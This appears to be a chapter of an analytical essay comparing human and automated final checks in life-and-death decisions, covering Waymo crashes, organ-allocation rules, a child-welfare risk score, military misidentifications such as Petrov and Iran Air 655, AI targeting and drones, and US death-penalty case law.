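A low average crash rate can hide a recurring driving error. The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Fault was mixed or unclear in four. Waymo wrote the accounts, but the pattern fits the company's crash statistics.

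When the software did contribute to a crash, it had usually stopped the car in the wrong place. One car that was not cleared for freeways entered one by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver swerving round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Arizona, a car ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Stopping is usually the safe choice when the software cannot interpret a situation, but a rule of always stopping will sometimes do harm.

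In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a person could have. NHTSA opened an investigation, and BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that the agency is considering whether the car was cautious enough for a school area. Waymo's braking figures don't show whether it was, because a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

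Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. The AI Incident Database includes reports that 13 Waymo taxis drove into closed or active freeway construction zones in Arizona and California between April and May 2026. These incidents look like the correlated errors described earlier, since one gap in the software can put many cars in the same danger within weeks.

Waymo's results also do not extend to other companies. Cruise, its main competitor in 2023, stopped driverless operation that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it did not publish comparable mileage.

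### Organ lists and the people who skip them

People have more freedom to depart from the computer's ranking in organ allocation. When someone dies and donates a kidney in the United States, a computer removes the patients whose blood or tissue does not match and ranks the rest. Under the kidney rules of the early 2020s, it sorted patients into priority groups and ordered each group by points. Patients earned one point for each year of waiting and four for having once donated an organ. A former donor who had waited one year would rank above an otherwise identical patient who had waited four. The points reflect a view about who deserves a kidney, and the computer applies that view to every patient.

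A local non-profit called an organ procurement organisation then offers the kidney to the patients' hospitals in order. A surgeon may refuse it because the donor was old or the kidney has been on ice too long. Each refusal takes time, and the kidney keeps deteriorating. If staff at the organisation fear that nobody will take the kidney, they may skip down the list to a patient whose hospital will accept it quickly.

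*Organ Transplant System ‘in Chaos’ as Waiting Lists Are Ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Rosenthal, Hansen and White (2025), found that organ procurement organisations skipped patients on the waiting list in nearly 20% of transplants from dead donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier. Sometimes an organisation let a favoured hospital choose which patient received the organ.

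Two changes around 2020 help to explain the increase. The government began to grade the organisations on how many organs they recovered and placed, and threatened to close the worst. New kidney rules also spread offers across more hospitals, which meant more calls. The organisations say that skipping saves organs that would otherwise go to waste. But the share of recovered kidneys that were not transplanted also rose, from about a fifth in 2019 to more than a quarter in 2023. This counts against their claim but doesn't refute it. They were also recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, and the waste might have been worse without skipping.

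The Times counted more than 1,200 people who died over five years after being skipped when they were near the top of a list. Being skipped did not cause all of these deaths, since some surgeons would have refused the organ and some patients would have died after the transplant. Each organ that was used also went to someone else. But every skipped patient, usually without knowing it, lost a place that the published rules had given them. The federal agency in charge, the Health Resources and Services Administration, has pressed the national transplant network to curb skipping that breaks the rules.

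A human override can undermine a fair rule as easily as it can correct a crude one. A transplant coordinator might skip forty names on the waiting list because a donated kidney will soon be unusable, or to please a busy hospital, and the entries in the record would look similar. Distinguishing the two requires coordinators to write down their reason at the time of each override and someone outside the organisation to check it.

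### A liver score with a five-year limit

Following the ranking strictly also has a drawback, as the British system for livers shows. Since 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults waiting for a liver from a dead donor. It predicts how much of the next five years a patient would live without a transplant, and how much with the liver available. The difference is the patient's score, and the patient with the highest score ranks first.

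*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2024) modelled the score and found that it favoured older patients over younger ones whose livers were equally diseased. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argued the same year that the five-year limit is an important cause of this.

Suppose a man of 60 would live one more year without a liver transplant and twelve with one, while a woman of 30 would live three years without it and thirty with it. The transplant would add 27 years to her life and 11 to his. But only the first five years count toward the score. Within that period he gains four years and she gains two, because she would have lived through the first three anyway, so he gets the liver.

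This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The predictions in the example are perfect, and the formula treats every patient alike. The dispute is over how to weigh long-term survival against preventing an imminent death. Someone who thinks a liver should go to whoever is closest to death could defend the result, but not someone who wants to save the most years of life or who thinks the young have the stronger claim because they have had less life so far.

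One advantage of such a rule is that outsiders can detect its bias. Researchers could enter invented patients into the British formula and see who ranked first, which they could not do with hundreds of American coordinators making private decisions by telephone. But finding the bias took years, and meanwhile a young patient's own doctors could do little about it.

### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

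The clearest field evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, home to Pittsburgh. When someone calls to report that a child may be abused or neglected, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Most of these are not life-and-death decisions, but a child left with a violent adult can die, and an investigation can lead to a child being taken from a family that cared for them well.

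Since 2016 a statistical model has helped with the decision. It uses county records to estimate the chance that officials will later remove the child from home, and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores require an investigation unless a supervisor waives it.

For a time the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared how workers responded to correct and incorrect ones. Workers overrode the recommendation more often when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

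This is stronger evidence than most of the laboratory findings on reviewers. The workers were experienced, the families were real, no researcher had planted the errors, and the workers had not chosen which calls would get a wrong score. They also had information the model lacked, since they heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves. A worker who saw a low score beside a long record of injuries had reason to distrust it.

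Review can do more harm than good even when workers overturn a larger share of wrong recommendations than of right ones. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a worker who overturned 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones would correct 20 errors and introduce 190.

A score also counts as "wrong" here only if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, whether or not the model was right about the child. A broken input may produce a score that plainly doesn't fit the family. When a working model misses a danger, its score may look reasonable, and the study can't show how often workers catch such misses.

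This model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which officials themselves decide, so it will repeat any tendency to remove children too readily from poor families. A model fitted to deaths that followed doctors' decisions to stop treatment has the same problem. When a worker decides against an investigation, abuse at home may never be discovered, and deaths are far too rare to make up for the missing data.

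*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of workers' decisions in the county with those the score alone would have produced. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the workers, and would have been 20 under the score alone. It is unclear whether the workers' decisions also kept children safer. That depends on which families they treated differently from the score, and the records do not show how those children would have fared under the other decision.

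### Who gets which cases

Nobody assigned the cases in these records at random, so some differences between human and machine results come from differences between the cases. For example, organ organisations skip the list more often for kidneys that are hard to place. Suppose hospitals use 60% of the kidneys offered out of order and 80% of the rest. If only 40% of the kidneys offered out of order would have found a patient by following the list, skipping it got an extra 20% of them used, even though the raw comparison favours following the list.

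Waymo's cars do not drive in the same mix of places, times and weather as human drivers. The company can adjust for district because officials count traffic by place, but not for time of day, because its figures for human mileage are annual averages. Its cities also have almost no snow, so comparing its cars with human drivers there gives no information about driving in snow.

The people using a system also differ from place to place. Allegheny's workers had the family's records and the authority to disagree with the model. A county that bought the same model but gave its staff two minutes a call could get much worse results. The model's developers also update it. Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, so a good average may not describe the current version.

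Authorities could remove some of this uncertainty by randomizing how they introduce changes. A transplant network could draw lots to decide which regions adopt a new rule first, then compare them with regions still waiting. A hotline could randomly vary whether workers see the score before or after they record their own view. Neither test would require denying a patient or a child help they would have received under existing rules, though where deaths are rare, it would still take years to count enough of them to compare.

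## Cases in which a human or a machine was the last check

Researchers can't randomly assign people or machines to check real missile alarms, so much of the evidence about last checks in war comes from single events that inquiries, journalists or the people involved later reconstructed. These accounts can show what the person saw, how long they had, and which fact would have changed the decision, all of which averages leave out.

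### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the strike. As Arab News recounts, he refused to confirm it, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

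Petrov had only minutes to decide, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and his superiors would have needed part of that time to respond. He later told the BBC that all the data suggested an attack. He also drew on a general belief about how a nuclear war would begin.

His reasoning was sound as a matter of probability. Suppose the system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 nights, and a first strike comes once in 100,000. Before anyone counts the missiles, an alarm is 100 times as likely to be false as real. Suppose also that half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only one real strike in 100 does. An alarm showing so few missiles is then 5,000 times as likely to be false as real. A computer could do the same calculation, but only if its designers had included the size of the attack.

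No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear strike, as Arab News says he did, because his superiors would still have had to believe the alarm and decide to retaliate. Petrov thought they would have believed it, and said they were lucky that he was on shift. If he was right, this was a dangerous case of noise, because the outcome depended on which officer was on duty.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

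The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew. Its sensor data showed an aircraft climbing steadily. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the data were accurate.

The trouble began when an operator picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14s used. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment kept picking up signals from around the airfield until he changed the setting by hand. The ship received the code only once. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the air-defence team had already decided it was an F-14.

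In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his screen, but he passed the report on without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. The captain was relying on large displays that could not show altitude.

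Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than a minute to make the final decision. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed. When the airliner was 20 miles away, he declined a request to fire because no electronic signals confirmed an attack. He fired when it was nine miles away and above 13,000 feet.

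A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects data that don't fit. Kahneman warned about this kind of confidence in a story, and scenario fulfillment is an extreme case of it.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome. He wrote that an aircraft at that height could still attack and that an attacker might fly in a civilian corridor or send a misleading code.

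If Crowe was right, the crew might have killed everyone on board even if it had read its screens correctly. The deeper problem would then be the burden of proof. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and nobody did in the time available. The threshold for firing was low. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark the year before, killing 37 sailors, and commanders had then received revised rules stressing that they didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing.

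According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a weaker source than the inquiry, the crew of the nearby USS Sides correctly identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

The US military was investigating itself, and it lacked evidence that Iran was best placed to provide, such as the flight recorder. These are reasons to be careful with its conclusion that Iran bore the main responsibility. Its account of the altitude error is more credible, because the ship's recordings contradicted the crew.

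### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system made the initial mistake in the shooting down of two allied aircraft. Patriot detects incoming missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

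The crew that shot down the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). MIT Technology Review explains that operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The system also sends friendly aircraft a coded question, and an aircraft with working equipment sends back a coded reply. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command attributed the incident to faulty equipment aboard the Tornado and said the crew that shot it down had followed existing procedures and believed they were firing in self-defence.

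The Defense Science Board put less of the blame on one aircraft. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Links between air-defence systems were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when stopping to question each target could let some missiles through.

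In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, almost certainly destroying all of them, and wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down a friendly aircraft about once every 20,000 sorties. But those two aircraft were among only eleven targets the batteries engaged. When real threats are rare, even a system that almost never mistakes a friend for an enemy can be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it fires.

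The board recommended more operator control, along with better identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Operator control would do little without the other changes. A sceptical operator who saw only an icon for an incoming missile could not have known whether the icon was correct, and doubting a correct one could kill the crew. Humans also made the same kind of mistake. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery thought to be an enemy missile site.

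### A platoon that had every advantage

In the next case, people made the mistake without a machine's recommendation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. His men were 20 hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

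Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos reports no deaths. He doesn't say how long he had to decide. He gave his account from memory 17 years later, and there is no published inquiry to check it against.

Three sources agreed, which would be strong evidence if they were independent. But the machine-gunners were probably looking where the snipers had told them to look, and everyone expected the enemy to come from nearby. The petty officers on the Vincennes may have reinforced one another in the same way. Crowe noted that three other people supported the report of a descending aircraft, but that it was unclear whether they had done so independently.

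### Twenty seconds a name in Gaza

In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for possible attack. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently.

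The 20-second figure rests on testimony from anonymous officers, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. It is also compatible with part of the army's reply, since an army can require an independent check while officers under pressure to approve many targets spend only seconds on it.

According to Arab News, Israel's analysts produced about 50 targets a year before they had such systems. With them, the number rose to as many as 100 a day. One officer could approve 100 names in about 33 minutes by spending 20 seconds on each, whereas spending an hour on each would take a dozen officers a full working day. In 20 seconds, an officer may notice a woman's name but can hardly find out whether a phone is still used by the same man as last month. By the review formula given earlier, such a check catches few errors, so the final error rate stays close to the machine's.

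Nobody outside the army can say how many people died because of a name that a longer check would have removed. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery had to decide quickly because something was flying towards them, but commanders who choose targets from a list can usually take longer over each one if they are willing to strike fewer.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the 2026 war with Iran, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements could be true even if officers approved the tools' recommendations without checking them.

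### Drones without a pilot

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been choosing its own aim point. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators had sent it towards the gas station, where its software was to pick out a target such as a propane tank. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

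Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found cameras and a small Nvidia computer in drones of this type, but no antenna through which a pilot could steer. It also reports that air-defence staff detected no radio signals from the group of about six drones. The computer's memory was not encrypted, and experts said it held images of the terrain and code for the kinds of object the drone was to attack.

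These findings differ in strength. A drone that cannot receive signals has no remote pilot, but it might still be flying to a fixed point that someone chose beforehand. Only the code shows that the software was selecting a target, and the public account of the code comes from officials in Ukraine, a party to the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* and other outlets' reports repeat the Times's findings without independently confirming them.

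Even if the account is right in every detail, these people died because the drone failed to fly over a building, not because the software mistook them for a target. A pilot watching through its camera might have steered around the building, or might also have crashed. People had already chosen to attack a gas station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

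An earlier attack by Ukraine may be a clearer example of software choosing whom to kill. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that about two years earlier, ten drones had used AI to find and attack Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, killing at least two. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drones were cut off from their communications link. Describing how the drones are used in a chosen area, Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

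He sells drones, so he has a reason to exaggerate. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, gave his claim some support by telling the Times that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. But nobody has published evidence from the site, and it is unclear how the software would have distinguished a fighting soldier from one who was wounded or surrendering.

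### Is a new situation harder for a machine?

Ramos concludes from his own mistake that a human should still make the decision, though he accepts that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him in 2009. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers read intention from context and social cues, while software matches the image to patterns from its training. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he doubts that more data or computing power will fix this. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

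Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, takes the opposite view in an article for the Modern War Institute, which also published Ramos. He gives the example of soldiers who see a white van in a combat zone after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They would look at how it moves, when it appears and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle use them too, but if they are only a feeling shaped by stress and tiredness, they are a poor basis for killing someone.

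Santoro answers the objection that every battle is new by arguing that a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive data should also be too unusual for one operator with seconds to decide. He would have people settle the balance between missed threats and civilian deaths when they design the system and write its rules. During operations, they would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong but would not try to correct individual decisions.

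The cases test both positions, because in each there was some fact that might have changed what happened.

| Case | The fact that mattered | Who or what had it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | A real attack would involve far more missiles | Petrov, but not the software |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The aircraft was climbing | The ship's system, but not the captain |
| Patriot, 2003 | The aircraft were friendly | Neither the software nor the crew |
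| Ranger platoon, 2009 | The men were aiming at the wrong place | None of Ramos's sources |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A building stood in the drone's path | Not the drone's software, or not in time |

Petrov's decision is good evidence for Ramos. Neither he nor the system had encountered a nuclear attack, but he knew something about war that nobody had built into the system. Santoro's symmetry fails here, because a person who has no experience of a situation may still have relevant knowledge from elsewhere. Santoro could reply that the designers should have included the size of the attack, but designers would have to think of every such fact in advance, which is the difficulty Meehl illustrated with the broken leg.

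The Vincennes case supports Santoro. An airliner crossing a gun battle was unusual, and the crew interpreted it as the attack they expected. Their experience and training made this mistaken interpretation more convincing. Ramos's platoon made a similar mistake while he was exercising the kind of judgement he wants to preserve. The Vincennes and Patriot shootings also count against his exception for uncluttered settings. An aircraft in an open sky is easy to detect, but radar alone may not show whose it is or what its pilot intends.

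The Patriot case is also a problem for Santoro's argument, because people had already used their judgement in designing the system, and much of that judgement was wrong for this war. They had built and trained for attacks by many enemy missiles. Monitoring for a general breakdown was not enough either. After the Patriot first shot down a friendly aircraft, the Army knew that the system could mistake one for a missile, but it shot down a second within weeks.

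Santoro's kind of monitoring works best where there are many similar decisions and time to audit them. An army could take 200 names at random from a target list, spend a day investigating each, and stop using the list if too many were wrong. With a nuclear alarm, there may be only one decision, and nobody can wait to see whether a pattern of errors emerges.

Santoro rejects the last-minute override for an operator who has "no more information than the system itself". That condition fits the Patriot crew well, and perhaps the officer with 20 seconds to read a name, but not Petrov. A human check is therefore most useful when the person can learn something the machine cannot, and has time to use it. The Vincennes case suggests also using the machine's evidence to check the human. Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have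 put that evidence in front of the captain before he fired.

The enemy can also create new situations on purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks so that drone software will not recognise them. A human pilot might recognise the tanks at once, but camouflage fools people too, and designers can retrain the software once they learn of the trick. Until they do, every drone with the same software may make the same mistake.

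None of these cases involved a language model, which might produce Petrov's argument from texts about nuclear strategy in its training data. Whether that would count as judgement in Ramos's sense is a philosophical question. These cases provide no evidence about whether a model would do it reliably during a real alarm.

### The cases nobody counts

People remember Petrov because he was right and a mistake could have led to nuclear war. But every alarm of a Soviet or American first strike has so far been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them would also have been right every time. Petrov's decision alone therefore doesn't show whether he used good judgement or would have dismissed any alarm. We would also be unlikely to hear of an officer who believed a false alarm if a superior quietly dismissed it.

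The known disasters are also a selected sample. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American ship, the USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that seemed threatening. That encounter takes up one sentence in the inquiry. Ships in the Gulf must have challenged many other aircraft without firing, but the inquiry was about one shooting and was not meant to count them. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often crews misjudged an aircraft, let alone whether a machine would have done so less often.

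Among these cases, only the Patriot's has a denominator for an error rate, and its 41,000 sorties are a rough measure of the opportunities for error. Some flights never came near a battery, while several batteries may have tracked the same flight many times. The Defense Science Board thought there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. It is also unclear how often an operator stopped the system from firing on a friendly aircraft, because there was no wreckage to investigate when that happened.

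Secrecy hides other cases or makes them impossible to classify. During the war with Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. Arab News reports that the United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part. People might have followed a machine's advice or made the mistake themselves.

Armed forces could collect better evidence by recording every time a person or a system identified a possible target, including the times nobody fired. Each record would need the machine's output, the person's own judgement, the time available to decide, and whatever investigators later learned about who was there. Armed forces would still learn more about the people they killed than about those they let go, because an attacker who turns back can look just like a civilian who was never a threat.

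## What courts learned from trying to make death sentences consistent

Death sentencing in the United States has long tested whether people can make fatal decisions consistently while judging each case on its own facts. Juries and judges chose the sentences without machines, and they did so after a trial, so lack of time explains little of what went wrong. From the 1970s on, the Supreme Court told the states to treat similar murderers alike, and also to let the jury or judge consider anything about the defendant that might justify sparing him.

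### From free choice to guided choice

In 1971 the Court still allowed states to leave the choice between death and prison entirely to the jury. *Capital Punishment Cases of 1976* opens with Justice John Marshall Harlan's warning from that year that it is hard to identify in advance which features of a murder and a murderer call for the death penalty.

A year later, in *Furman v. Georgia*, five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that system, though they did not agree on a single opinion. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Furman v. Georgia*, the objection was that some juries imposed death while others gave prison to large numbers of similar defendants for the same crime. Justice Potter Stewart compared receiving a death sentence to being struck by lightning. He wrote that many other people had committed crimes just as bad, and that those sentenced to death were "a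 capriciously selected random handful". He was describing noise, since a man's life could depend on which jury he got. Stewart added that if the selection had any pattern, it was race, which would be bias.

States responded in opposite ways. Georgia still let juries choose the sentence but guided their choice. Jurors could consider death only if they found, beyond reasonable doubt, at least one aggravating circumstance from a list in the statute, such as killing a police officer or killing during an armed robbery. Even then, they could choose prison. The state's highest court then compared each death sentence with the penalties in similar cases. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this system in 1976 by seven votes to two, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gregg v. Georgia*.

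North Carolina instead made death sentences automatic for first-degree murder, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that law in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). James Woodson was in a car during the robbery and killing, and said the others had threatened him into helping. The law made no distinction between him and the man who fired. The deciding opinion objected that such a law excluded "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind". It also reasoned that because death is so different from any prison term, the state needs to be surer that death is the right punishment for the particular person. The ruling spared Woodson and 120 others, and he left prison in 1993, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life*.

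A mandatory sentence may not even produce consistency. *Woodson v. North Carolina* (Lewis, 2022) describes the concern that jurors will base their verdict on fear that the penalty is too harsh. Jurors who can't openly spare a defendant's life can acquit him of first-degree murder instead, using the same discretion in a verdict they don't have to explain.

In 1978 the Court extended the requirement of individual judgement to laws that allowed some mitigation but not enough. LexPlug's *Lockett v. Ohio* recounts that Sandra Lockett had driven the getaway car for a pawnshop robbery. Ohio let the judge consider only a limited range of mitigating facts. Four justices concluded that in nearly every capital case the sentencer must be free to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the crime, that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. In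 1982 a majority applied this to a young defendant in Oklahoma, where the courts had counted only his youth as mitigating.

### The Baldus study

Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was one of four robbers at a Georgia furniture store where a white police officer was shot dead in 1978. The jury found two aggravating circumstances, heard no mitigating evidence from the defence and recommended death. McCleskey later challenged the sentence with a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) reports the study's raw figures.

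| Defendant | Victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 70% | 22% |
| White | White | 32% | 8% |
| White | Black | 19% | 3% |
| Black | Black | 15% | 1% |

Overall, 7% of white defendants received death sentences, compared with 4% of Black defendants. Most Black defendants were accused of killing Black people; the rounded rates imply that only about one in seven had a white victim. Cases with Black victims seldom ended in a death sentence, so the lower overall rate for Black defendants does not show that the system favoured them.

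The researchers collected data on 230 other variables that might explain the differences. In a model that allowed for 39 of them, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The defendant's own race made little difference in that model, with a ratio of 1.1.

Baldus testified that race mattered most in cases of medium severity. In the worst cases, nearly everyone agreed on a death sentence, and the effect of race disappeared. In the middle range, where he placed McCleskey's case, 34.4% of defendants with white victims received death sentences, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims. If the cases were otherwise alike, applying the lower rate to defendants with white victims would have eliminated about 58% of their death sentences. This is consistent with Justice William Brennan's statement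 in dissent that the jury would more likely than not have spared McCleskey if his victim had been Black.

The trial judge had rejected the study. According to the opinion on FindLaw, he found gaps in the data and noted that adding 20 more variables to the largest model made the effect of race much less statistically significant. He also objected that this model's r² was below 0.48, which he took to mean that it failed to predict half of the cases. But r² is the share of the variation in sentences that a model accounts for, not the share of cases it predicts correctly. Death sentences were so rare that someone who predicted prison every time would have been right in at least 93% of cases. The low r² does show that the model left much of the variation unexplained, which could have been noise or jurors' responses to facts the researchers didn't record. The same doubt applies to the hospital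 records on withdrawing life support.

### Why McCleskey lost

The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but upheld the sentence, five to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that to prove unequal treatment, McCleskey had to show that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Courts accept statistics as proof of discrimination in hiring, where one employer applies much the same criteria to every applicant and can be asked to explain the results. The Georgia figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each of which weighed many facts about one defendant.

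The majority rejected the claim that the punishment was cruel and unusual because it saw the risk of prejudice as part of a discretion that also protects defendants. A jury can refuse to impose death or convict of a lesser crime, and the prosecution cannot appeal that leniency. Powell conceded that "the power to be lenient [also] is the power to discriminate", but he would not give up leniency to prevent discrimination. He also worried that accepting the study would open every other criminal penalty to similar challenges.

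The demand for proof about one jury resembles the puzzle of the hundred prisoners, in which a 99% probability of guilt does not seem enough to convict any particular man. Reluctance to rely on group figures protects the accused in the puzzle, but in McCleskey's case it kept a death sentence in place. It was less cautious in his case, because wrongly upholding a death sentence does far more harm than holding a new sentencing hearing. If most of the sentences in the middle range depended on the victim's race, a rule that requires proof case by case could leave nearly all of them standing.

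*Furman's Phoenix in McCleskey's Flaw* (Haberman, 2024) criticises Powell's concern about other penalties on different grounds. The Court had justified its special rules for capital cases by saying that death is unlike other punishments, so it could have limited this ruling to death sentences too. Powell later named *McCleskey* as the case in which he most wished he had voted differently, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*.

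### Blackmun and Scalia

In *Callins v. Collins* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Bruce Callins, whom Texas was about to execute for killing a man in a tavern. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, and Justice Antonin Scalia answered him. Both thought the Court had imposed two demands that no state could meet at the same time.

Blackmun had dissented in *Furman* and voted in 1976 to uphold Georgia's new system. He wrote that he had struggled for more than 20 years to help make the death penalty fair. He now concluded that rules strict enough to remove arbitrariness would stop jurors from considering the whole person, and that giving them enough freedom to do so would let arbitrariness back in. His best example was Johnny Penry's case in Texas, where jurors had to answer three set questions and a unanimous yes to all three required the judge to impose death. Penry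 had evidence of an intellectual disability and of abuse as a child, but the questions did not let the jury give it full effect. Texas had limited discretion, as *Furman* required, and the Court overturned the sentence because of those limits. "From this day forward, I no longer shall tinker with the machinery of death," Blackmun wrote. He thought both demands were right, so he concluded that the death penalty had to end.

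Scalia concluded instead that if the Court's two demands together forbid the death penalty, at least one of them must be wrong, because the text of the Constitution permits it. The Constitution says the state may not take a life without due process of law, which implies that it may do so with due process. In 1990 he had already said he would stop enforcing the requirement of unrestricted mercy.

The conflict between the two demands doesn't show whether Scalia or Blackmun was right. When a practice can't satisfy both of two demands, one can abandon the practice or drop a demand, and the choice depends on how well founded each demand is. Scalia judged the demands by the text and history of the Constitution, while Blackmun judged them by what fairness requires when the state kills someone. A person who accepts Blackmun's moral argument could still agree with Scalia that judges had no authority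 to impose it.

### Mercy in one direction

Justice John Paul Stevens denied that the demands for consistency and discretion conflict. LexPlug's *Walton v. Arizona* describes his picture of sentencing as a pyramid. At the base, objective criteria reduce the number of murderers who can face death. At the top, the jury considers each of the few who remain and may spare anyone for any good reason. Consistent rules therefore decide who is eligible, and jurors can use their discretion only to spare people, not to condemn anyone the law has excluded.

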